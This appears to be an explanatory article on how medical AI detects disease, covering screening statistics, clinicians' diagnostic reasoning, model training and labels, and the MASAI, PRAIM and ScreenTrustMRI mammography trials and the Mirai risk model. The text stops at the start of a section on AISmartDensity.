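# Where AI outperforms clinicians: early disease detection, diagnostic reasoning and the division of clinical work

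## How detection is measured, and how clinicians and models reach a judgement

Medical artificial intelligence covers computer systems that help detect or diagnose disease. Most use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some analyse images and signals, such as mammograms (breast X-rays), CT scans and recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Others are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can give a diagnosis from a written case. Models now match or exceed clinicians on some of these tasks, especially in finding disease that people overlook or cannot see. The value of such a result to patients depends on what the researchers measured, what they compared the model with, and where they got the answers used to train it.

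### Looking for disease in people who feel well

Sub-clinical disease is disease that has not yet caused symptoms or come to a clinician's notice. Pancreatic cancer can stay in this state for more than a year. A team led by the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, used a model named REDMOD to find warning signs of the cancer on routine CT scans an average of 475 days before diagnosis, according to International Business Times' *AI Spots Hidden Signs of Pancreatic Cancer Years Before Diagnosis* (2026). Screening means testing people without symptoms to find such disease early. Nearly everyone screened is healthy, which is the main reason screening is difficult.

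Researchers judge a test against a reference standard, which is an answer they trust more than the test itself, such as a biopsy or a period of follow-up. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test or reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Both start from the patient's true state, which nobody in the clinic knows yet. A woman called back for more tests wants to know how likely she is to have cancer now that the reader has flagged her. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease.

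If 8 in 1,000 women have breast cancer, a reader with 80% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity will, on average, find 6.4 of the cancers and miss 1.6. The reader will also wrongly flag 1.5% of the 992 women without cancer, or about 15. In total, the reader flags about 21 women, roughly 30% of whom have cancer. These rates are realistic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports 80.5% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity for AI-supported reading in MASAI, a large Swedish trial.

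Now keep the reader and change the disease to one that 10 people in 100,000 have. The reader finds 8 of them and misses 2. But 1.5% of 99,990 healthy people is about 1,500 false alarms, and the share of flagged people who are ill falls to about 0.5%. In general, with prevalence standing for the share of the tested people who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

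When prevalence is very low, false alarms dominate the result of this formula, and better sensitivity barely helps. Even a reader who found all 10 ill people would be right about only 0.7% of those flagged. To get back to 30%, specificity would have to rise from 98.5% to about 99.98%. This is why *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* accepts a sensitivity of 60–80% in a cancer screening test but calls for a specificity of 98% or more. False alarms cause anxiety, lead to further tests that are often invasive, and take up the health system's capacity. The specificity required also depends on the follow-up procedure, because a needless skin biopsy does little harm but a needless laparoscopy (surgery to look inside the abdomen) does much more.

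Plain accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is a bad guide here. Someone who cleared all 1,000 women without looking at any images would be right 99.2% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the reader in the example.

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* states that sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable for a given test, while predictive values vary with prevalence. This makes some published predictive values easy to misread. In *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, Grunau and Linn (2018) note that the researcher often sets the prevalence in an accuracy study, for example by assembling 100 people with a disease and 100 without. In such a study, the reader from the earlier example would have a positive predictive value of 98%.

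Physicians find this arithmetic hard too. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students and asked how sure they were of each answer. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of participants answered wrongly, and confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students. The 19 specialists and senior physicians scored better than the 11 residents, but these groups are small. The usual mistakes are confusing sensitivity with predictive value and ignoring how rare the disease is. People make fewer errors when they count patients, as in the example of the 1,000 women, than when they use percentages, but they still make some.

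### Scores and thresholds

Most models put out a score, often between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more ill people and flags more healthy ones. One model therefore has many possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity, and researchers often summarise them in a single number, the AUC. It is the chance that the model scores a random ill person above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.)

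Suppose two ill people score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an ill person with a healthy one, and the ill person has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. With the threshold at 0.7, the model flags only the person at 0.9, which gives a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 100%. At 0.35, it flags both ill people and one healthy person, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 67%. The AUC does not depend on the threshold or on prevalence, so it helps in comparing models but not in predicting how many false alarms a clinic will face.

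Pancreatic cysts are an example of this choice. They often turn up on scans ordered for other reasons, and most stay benign. In Touch with Science's *AI could help gauge cancer risk after a scan* (2026) describes a model, built by Arya Haj Mirzaian and colleagues, that estimates cancer risk from written scan reports and medical records. Among scans whose reports did not already mention a suspicious mass, the model flagged about 82% of those followed within a year by cancer or a high-grade precancerous change, and about 9% of the rest. If we assume, for illustration, that 10 in every 1,000 such scans are followed by either outcome, the model would flag about 8 of those 10 and 89 others, so about one flag in twelve would be right. Whether the flags are worth following up depends on what the follow-up involves and how much earlier treatment helps, neither of which the AUC measures.

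For the same reason, a headline such as International Business Times's "nearly twice as sensitive as radiologists", about the REDMOD result, means little unless the reader also knows how many healthy people the model and the radiologists each flagged.

### How clinicians reason

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) note in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the medical education literature has no agreed definition of clinical reasoning. Four decades of experiments on doctors have nonetheless produced a fairly consistent picture, and Schmidt and Mamede (2020) tell its history in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*. In the 1970s, researchers hoping to isolate and teach the experts' method had physicians and students think aloud while they interviewed people playing patients. The physicians formed one or a few hypotheses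 early in the encounter, then gathered information to confirm or refute them. The students used the same method, but the experts had better hypotheses. A doctor's success on one case also did not predict success on the next, even within one specialty. Researchers concluded that expertise lay in knowledge and how the mind organises it.

The best-known account of that organisation is the illness script, a clinician's stored picture of how a disease typically arises, presents and develops. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) gives the case of a young woman who comes in holding the left side of her head and says that the headache "started slowly". These cues bring the physician's migraine script to mind, mostly unconsciously, and the physician then expects the pain to be severe and pulsating and light to bother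 her. The physician checks these expectations with a few questions. If the answers fit, the physician may assume other features of migraine, such as relief after sleep, without asking about them. The physician then finds a fever, which is not part of the migraine script, and thinks of a second script, brain abscess. Both conditions are now on the differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, and the physician looks for facts that would distinguish them. Each new finding strengthens one script or weakens another until one fits well enough to act on. The case also becomes part of the physician's scripts, which is one reason two experts can approach the same problem differently.

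Researchers have disputed how far this is real hypothesis-testing. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* recounts the doubts of Christine McGuire, who argued in 1985 that a diagnosis which "pops" into a doctor's head within moments looks more like pattern-matching than deduction. In the dual-process account, now the dominant one, fast, automatic recognition supplies the candidate diagnoses, and slow, deliberate analysis checks them. Fast recognition is more accurate than its reputation suggests. Schmidt and Mamede report that radiologists could detect abnormalities with around 70% accuracy after seeing an image for 200 milliseconds. But in one experiment they describe, resemblance to an earlier case shifted the diagnosis even when the two patients shared only an irrelevant detail, such as occupation.

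Sánchez finds that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic error as cognitive biases do, and that training doctors to resist bias has had inconsistent results. The evidence therefore does not support blaming error on haste and prescribing slower thinking. Human working memory holds about four chunks of information, so a doctor can weigh only a few competing diagnoses at once, and vigilance drops with fatigue and a heavy caseload. Relying on scripts is a further limit, because they contain only patterns that a clinician has learned from teaching or experience, and so cannot include a sign that nobody has ever connected with a disease.

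### How a model is trained

A model receives an image as a grid of numbers and turns it into a score. The model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, called weights. To set the weights, developers need examples and labels. A label is the answer the model is trained to predict for an example, such as cancer or no cancer.

Untrained weights give worthless scores. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the scores get further from the labels. A common choice for yes-or-no questions is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the scan shows a cancer and the model put the chance at 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.9 it would have been 0.11. The program uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to lower the loss a little. It makes the adjustments and repeats the process with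 the next batch, many thousands of times. A model can also reach a low loss by memorising its examples, so researchers then test it on patients they kept out of the training data.

This procedure adjusts the weights to respond to whatever predicts the label in the training data. That may be a shortcut, a feature with no sound link to the disease. For example, if a hospital sends its sickest patients to one particular scanner, the model can lower its loss by using traces of that scanner in the image.

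*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of training a language model. First, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text, which needs no labels because the text itself contains the answers. Some developers continue this stage on medical material; EHR-R1's developers used 3.5 million patient records. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example questions with good answers, often with the reasoning written out. Medical experts write or check the best of these examples, but experts are expensive, so many developers use a stronger model to generate examples instead. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training program adjusts the model's weights to favour those that earn a higher reward. The reward can depend only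 on whether a multiple-choice answer is correct, or it can combine ratings of accuracy, safety and coherence.

Ren and colleagues describe ideal medical reasoning as a cycle of proposing diseases that could explain the findings, working out what else each would produce, and weighing the evidence as it comes in. This is close to what the physicians of the 1970s did aloud. A model can write out such a cycle fluently, but Jiang and colleagues stress that a coherent rationale does not prove the model reached its answer that way. They also cite work by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's correctness on exam questions only weakly predicted its correctness on real cases.

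### Where the label comes from

*Artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* lists expert annotations, pathology and, occasionally, clinical follow-up as the main sources of labels for medical images. The choice of source largely determines what a model can discover.

If the training labels are clinicians' opinions, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces those opinions, including the mistakes. An early tumour that every radiologist reads as normal is labelled "normal" in the training data, and training then discourages the model from using the signs that might have revealed it. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer complains that the field has adopted this approach wholesale, and cites a well-known 2016 model for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In Obermeyer's view, such models automate human judgement and will reproduce its errors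 at scale.

A model that learns to imitate the opinions of many clinicians may well outperform a typical member of the group, because it can average out their individual mistakes and does not tire. It is harder to show that the model outperforms the group's shared judgement. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, the reference standard was the majority vote of three specialist radiologists, so if the model had found something real that the specialists missed, it would have been marked wrong.

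If the label instead comes from an independent fact, such as a later biopsy or a different test, some images that clinicians called normal will be labelled "cancer". The loss on those images can fall only if they differ in some way from images of people who stayed well. If they do, the model can learn the difference, even if it is a sign that clinicians have never used or named. REDMOD was tested against the same kind of label, since a diagnosis made more than a year after the scan showed that the scan had held early cancer.

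Labels based on independent facts also have weaknesses. A biopsy result exists only for patients someone chose to biopsy, so the label is missing for those whose risk clinicians failed to notice. The fact chosen as the label can also be a poor measure of what the algorithm is meant to identify. Sánchez recounts an audit, based on 49,618 primary care patients at one hospital, of a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care. Its developers had used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. The algorithm predicted spending well, but less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it picked too few Black patients. When the auditors simulated a version that used a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

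### What a model is compared with

Studies of medical AI make three different comparisons, and a good result in one does not carry over to the next.

The cheapest kind of study compares the model with clinicians on the same cases, usually stored ones. It continues an old line of psychology research comparing clinical judgement with statistical formulas. It can show whether the model or the clinicians are more accurate under the conditions of the test. Those conditions may put the clinicians at a disadvantage, because in a clinic they could talk to the patient or order another scan.

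Another comparison gives the model to some clinicians and withholds it from others. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to the model did not measurably help the physicians. They may have asked it the wrong questions, or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression. With only 50 physicians and six cases, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

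A model that is worse than a radiologist overall can still improve the radiologist's results if it catches cancers the radiologist misses and does not add too many false alarms.

Neither comparison measures whether patients live longer or recover better. To measure that, researchers have to assign patients to care with or without the model and follow them, which takes many people and often years. Many trials instead measure outcomes that take less time to observe. One trial that Sánchez reviews tested software that detects a blocked large artery on stroke patients' brain scans and alerts the treating team. Across four stroke centres and 243 treated patients, the procedure to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner with the software. This is encouraging because minutes matter in stroke, but the researchers had sized the trial to detect a change in treatment times, and it could not establish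 whether patients were less disabled afterwards.

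## Reading screening mammograms: the MASAI trial in Sweden

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram every 18 months to two years. As in most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is called double reading, and they recall the woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could let radiologists skip most second readings without missing more cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, described the method and the results for the first 80,000 women. They cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading takes a great deal of specialist time, and many countries are short of breast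 radiologists.

### Why readers miss cancers

A screening radiologist may read hundreds of mammograms a week, and only about five in every 1,000 lead to a cancer diagnosis. Some cancers are hard to see. Glandular tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, so a dense breast can hide a tumour that would stand out in a fatty one. Other cancers show only as a few specks of calcium or a slight distortion of the tissue. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a prospective observational study, puts the share of cancers that Germany's programme detects at 70% to 72%, even though two readers examine each mammogram.

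Most of the rest are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 women's mammograms (31%) and none in the other 82. More careful reading could therefore prevent perhaps a third of interval cancers, and probably fewer, because signs are easier to see when the reader knows that cancer followed. Catching the others would require software that detects signs people cannot see, or a different kind of scan, such as the MRI offered to selected women in another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI.

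### The first computer aids

Computers have been marking suspicious spots on mammograms since the 1990s. The early programs, known as computer-aided detection, mostly searched for features that engineers had specified, such as clusters of bright specks. Lång and colleagues describe a study by Fenton and colleagues of what happened after clinics introduced these programs. Detection of in-situ cancer, in which the abnormal cells have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue, rose by 34%, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, though this could have been due to chance. Detection of invasive cancer did not rise. The programs also increased false alarms and costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that using them in screening could not be justified.

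The newer systems use deep learning, in which a network with many layers learns its own features during training. MASAI used one called Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from more than ten countries. The labels for over 10,000 cancers came from biopsies, and the developers also marked cancers that were visible on earlier mammograms but that radiologists had missed, so the labels did not simply repeat radiologists' opinions.

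Transpara also gives the whole examination a single risk score. A clinic can use the score to decide how much attention each mammogram should get, which it could not do from the marks alone.

### How the trial worked

After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her images to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. In the AI group, reading went as follows:

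1. Transpara scored the examination from 1 to 10. The developers had calibrated the scale to put roughly a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologist looked at the images without the marks first and then switched them on.
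4. The software flagged the 1% or so of examinations with the highest risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. Radiologists made every decision to recall or clear a woman, and could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

The investigators wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on examinations they knew were low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on those they knew were high-risk. Other designs hide the software's output until later to limit automation bias, the tendency to follow such output when it is wrong.

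Most of the cancers found in the AI group were in the examinations with the highest risk score, 10. Half of the first 80,000 women were in this group, and 2,875 of their examinations scored 10. Those examinations contained 208 of the group's 244 detected cancers, or one in every 14 examinations. The 30,464 examinations scoring 1 to 7 contained six of the cancers, or about one in 5,000. But these figures count only the cancers that radiologists found, and low-scoring examinations had only one reader. A cancer missed in one of those examinations would appear later as an interval cancer, if at all.

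Radiologists often overruled the software. They recalled only 39% of the women whose examinations it had flagged as extra high risk, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. If the radiologists had recalled every woman with a risk score of 10, the recall rate would have been at least 7% instead of 2%. MASAI tested radiologists working with AI, so its results do not show how the software would perform alone.

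### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomised 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden and excluded 19 from the analysis. Only 172 of the women who came for screening declined to take part, so the participants closely resemble the women who normally attend. Hernström and colleagues report the cancers found at screening and the reading workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) gives the results after two years of follow-up.

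| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

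Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, an increase of 29%, with only seven more false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the increase (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) was 9% to 51%. Of the women recalled, 30.5% in the AI group had cancer, compared with 25.5% in the other group.

The 44% fall in readings follows almost automatically from the triage rule. Each of the 53,043 women in the AI group had one reading. About 3,800 had a second because their examinations scored 10, and another 368 because the software had failed to produce a score. Two radiologists also met to reach consensus on 2,023 examinations, which brings the total to about 61,260 readings, almost exactly the number recorded. The more important finding is that detection did not suffer when most second readings were removed. The trial did not measure the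 time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated it from the first 80,000 women, about 40,000 in each group. One radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour would have needed 4.6 months less for the AI group's readings than for the other group's.

It is harder to know why detection rose, because the radiologists in the AI group had the scores, the marks and fewer second readers, and no group had just one of these. Kristina Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that the investigators are now running the software on the other group's mammograms to see where the readers' decisions differed.

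### Interval cancers, and the 12% in the headlines

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. Before the trial, the investigators decided that AI-supported reading should lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. This made it a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than an acceptable amount. That is a reasonable aim when the new method has another advantage, in this case much less reading.

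The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. But the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third in interval cancers to a rise of 18%, including no difference. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. If the two methods were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The investigators had planned to test for a reduction as a secondary hypothesis, and this result does not establish one.

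Much of the coverage reported a reduction in interval cancers anyway. AusDoc's headline was *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* listed "12 per cent fewer" among the findings. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval*, went further, describing "significant decreases". The ASCO Post correctly reported the result as non-inferior.

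The same caution applies to the more dangerous interval cancers. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers and the control group had 89. The counts were 38 and 48 for cancers larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced, and 43 and 59 for the more aggressive molecular types. All three differences favour AI, which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive. The differences are also not independent evidence, because one tumour can count in all three comparisons. Even for the largest difference, 43 against 59, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten.

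### Would the extra cancers have caused harm?

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the woman. She may have unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy, and no one can tell her case from that of a woman whose life screening saved. Researchers can detect overdiagnosis only by comparing groups over time, because finding dangerous cancers earlier should reduce the number that turn up later, while finding harmless ones will not.

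MASAI has so far provided only part of this comparison. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening and 11 fewer diagnosed between screenings. Since randomisation made the groups alike, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, AI-supported reading would have prevented only about 37 interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would have been found at the next screening or later, and others might never have been found.

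This also affects how to read the rise in sensitivity, because finding a harmless cancer at screening raises the figure as much as finding a deadly one. The trial's sensitivity figures match the cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) is 80.5%, and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) is 73.8%.

In-situ cancers are the main worry, because some of them never become invasive. Radiologists found 68 in the AI group and 45 in the control group. According to Allegretto, sensitivity for in-situ cancer was still no better with AI, at 90.7% against 91.8%. Only seven in-situ cancers surfaced between screenings in the AI group and four in the control group, so sensitivity was bound to be high however many the radiologists found. Finding 23 more did not reduce the number that surfaced in the following two years.

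The investigators discuss overdiagnosis in each of their papers on detection. In 2023, Lång and colleagues called the rise in in-situ cancers potentially concerning and suggested that the software might be oversensitive to calcium specks. They also suggested that the rise might be temporary, because the first round of screening with a more sensitive method finds cancers that earlier rounds missed, and detection should then level off. In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the tumours' grades. Each group had three low-grade tumours of the milk ducts, the grade most likely to be harmless. Of the 21 extra duct tumours, 12 were high-grade, which often become invasive. The other nine were intermediate, and the investigators accept that these could add to overdiagnosis.

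This is a good answer for in-situ cancer, but slow-growing invasive cancers can be overdiagnosed too. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. There were also more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type (16 against 6). Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which would be expected from either earlier detection or overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* says the pattern suggests "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That may be right, but it is too early to be confident.

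MASAI has no mortality data. The investigators sized the trial to measure interval cancers, and two years is too short to see an effect on deaths from breast cancer, which often takes many years to kill. They plan to follow the women through the next screening round and count advanced cancers, which would be better evidence than detection rates. Lång and colleagues cite tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, as a discouraging precedent. It also finds more cancers at screening, but researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

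### PRAIM and the other prospective studies

The largest study of AI in breast screening, PRAIM, took place in Germany and was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

With Vara's system, two radiologists still read each examination. The software tags more than half of examinations as normal and applies a "safety net" to the 1.5% it scores as most suspicious. If a radiologist judges one of these normal, an alert marks the suspicious area and the radiologist must reconsider. In the AI group, radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times, and 204 of the women in those 1,077 cases had cancer. The second radiologist might have caught some of those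 cancers anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

Eisemann and colleagues report 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no increase in recalls. These figures are adjusted; the raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a rise of only about 8%. The radiologists chose, examination by examination, whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal quickly, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This moved suspicious mammograms into the comparison group and made AI look worse than it was. The researchers therefore had to change their planned analysis, giving more weight to examinations about equally likely to be read with or without AI. They checked the method by simulation and in several other ways, and it seems sound. Still, the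 17.6% depends on a statistical model in a way that MASAI's 29% does not.

Overdiagnosis is a bigger concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. In-situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, accounting for more than half of the extra cancers detected. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues do not determine how much of the increase is overdiagnosis. When they published, they had no data on interval cancers and expected to need two to three years of follow-up to get them.

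They also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. This is the closest either study comes to AI working without a radiologist, but no one tried it on patients.

Hernström and colleagues describe two other prospective studies, one from Sweden and one from Hungary, in which adding AI to a single reader raised detection by only 4% to 5% over double reading. Neither was randomised, since both compared the two ways of reading on the same women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which is relevant to replacing the second reader in Britain, tested Google's system on 115,973 stored mammograms and then ran it on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care. The scores on the new cases differed enough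 from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. MASAI used one make of mammography machine and one version of the software, so a clinic with different equipment could not assume that Transpara's cut-offs would sort its patients in the same way.

Newer software may not help much with interval cancers, which matter most here. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a later one on Norwegian data. The later version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

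How well MASAI's results apply elsewhere also depends on how mammograms were read before AI was introduced. Most of MASAI's 16 radiologists were experienced, and they recalled only about 2% of women, compared with nearly 4% in PRAIM. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so AI cannot save them a second reading. Amy Patel, a breast radiologist interviewed by Hall, called for similar studies with single readers in the United States.

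## Finding risk in mammograms read as normal: the ScreenTrustMRI trial

More careful reading of mammograms would not prevent most interval cancers. ScreenTrustMRI, a trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, used software differently from MASAI. Radiologists read the mammograms as usual, then the software scored those they had judged normal. The investigators offered an MRI scan to some of the women with the highest scores. MRI with an injected contrast agent shows tumours largely by their blood supply, so it can find cancers that dense tissue hides on a mammogram. But it costs much more than mammography, and hospitals have too few scanners and trained staff to offer it to everyone.

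### What a normal mammogram can contain

A mammogram read as normal can get a high score for three reasons. The image may show a cancer that the radiologists overlooked. It may show tissue that could hide a cancer, which is called masking. Or it may show features of a breast that has no cancer yet but is more likely to develop one.

Each cause calls for a different response. If radiologists overlooked a cancer, a second look at the mammogram, which takes minutes, may be enough. If tissue may be hiding a cancer, the woman needs a different kind of scan. If she is only at risk of a future cancer, an MRI today will find nothing, and more frequent screening would make more sense.

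In *Forskningsrapport* (Strand, 2026), Fredrik Strand, who led the trial, cites a re-examination of 1,012 interval cancers in Spain. Radiologists had missed 23% of them at screening, and another 17% had shown only minimal signs. About 11% did not show on a mammogram even at diagnosis. The remaining 48% showed at diagnosis but not at screening, because tissue had hidden them or they had grown since.

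### How Mirai estimates risk

Adam Yala, Regina Barzilay and colleagues at MIT introduced Mirai, the best-known model of future breast cancer risk, in 2021. It uses one screening examination to estimate a woman's chance of being diagnosed with breast cancer within one, two, three, four and five years. Karimian, Belharbi and colleagues describe Mirai's structure in *Single-Exam Mammography Risk Prediction with Privileged History Distillation* (2026) because they reuse parts of it in a newer model.

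An examination has four images, two of each breast. A network known as the image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers that summarises its visual patterns. Another network combines the four lists into one that describes the whole examination. Mirai can also take in risk factors such as age, and it estimates them from the images when nobody supplies them. The last part, the additive hazard layer, uses all this to compute a baseline B and five yearly amounts, H₁ to H₅, none of which can be negative. The risk of a diagnosis within k years is then:

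risk within k years = σ(B + H₁ + … + Hₖ), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose B is −5 and the yearly amounts are 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The one-year risk is σ(−4.7), or 0.9%, and the five-year risk is σ(−3.9), or 2.0%. Since the yearly amounts can only add to the baseline, the five-year risk can never be lower than the four-year risk, as it easily could be with five separately trained models.

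Mirai is trained to predict whether a patient will later be diagnosed with breast cancer. Its training labels don't distinguish between cancers that radiologists overlooked, cancers hidden by breast tissue, and cancers that had not yet begun, so its score combines the risk of all three.

RSNA's *AI Tool Identifies Women at High Risk of Interval Breast Cancer* describes a test of Mirai on more than 100,000 British screening mammograms. According to ICT&Health's *AI predicts women at high risk of aggressive breast cancer*, the 20% of women with the highest scores accounted for up to 42% of the interval cancers, about twice what random selection would capture. The predictions were most accurate for the first year after the mammogram, which suggests that many of these cancers were already present when it was taken. They were slightly less accurate for women with extremely dense breasts, whose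 cancers radiologists are most likely to miss.

### What Mirai relies on

Mirai responds partly to differences between the two breasts. In 2024, Donnelly and colleagues built a simplified version called AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's image encoder but replaces the later layers with a comparison of the left and right breasts. *Explicitly Aligned Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction from Variable-Length Screening Histories* (Thrun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites AsymMirai as evidence that asymmetry can predict cancer. Radiologists also look for asymmetry, because a tumour usually starts on one side.

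Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, looked for patterns that recur across many women. They cut 72,268 mammograms from NYU Langone Health in New York into small squares and ran each square through Mirai's encoder. A clustering program then grouped the squares that the encoder represented similarly, and the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to find which groups were associated with a cancer diagnosis within five years.

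The groups associated with higher risk had a more uneven texture. Some showed dense glandular tissue, some showed line patterns like the distortion a tumour can cause, and others showed scattered specks of calcium, all plausible signs of risk. But two groups consisted mostly of skin markers and biopsy clips, the tiny metal markers that doctors leave in the breast after taking a sample. A clip carries some information because women who have needed a biopsy are at higher risk on average, but it is still a shortcut, since it reflects a woman's medical history and not her tissue. Women at a hospital that uses fewer clips could get lower scores for the same risk.

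This evidence is indirect. The researchers used their own statistical model, so their results show which of the encoder's patterns are associated with cancer, but not how much Mirai's later layers depend on those patterns. Digitally removing the clips and measuring how far Mirai's scores fell would be a more direct test.

Mirai also does not use earlier mammograms, which radiologists routinely compare with the current one. Newer models do, and they predict risk several years ahead more accurately, but Karimian and colleagues show that two of these models lose accuracy when the earlier images are missing. Those images are often missing in practice, for example when a woman has changed clinics or is attending for the first time.

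### AISmartDensity

Researchers at the Karolinska Institute and KTH Royal Institute of Technology built the software for ScreenTrustMRI, AISmartDensity, to score the three causes separately.

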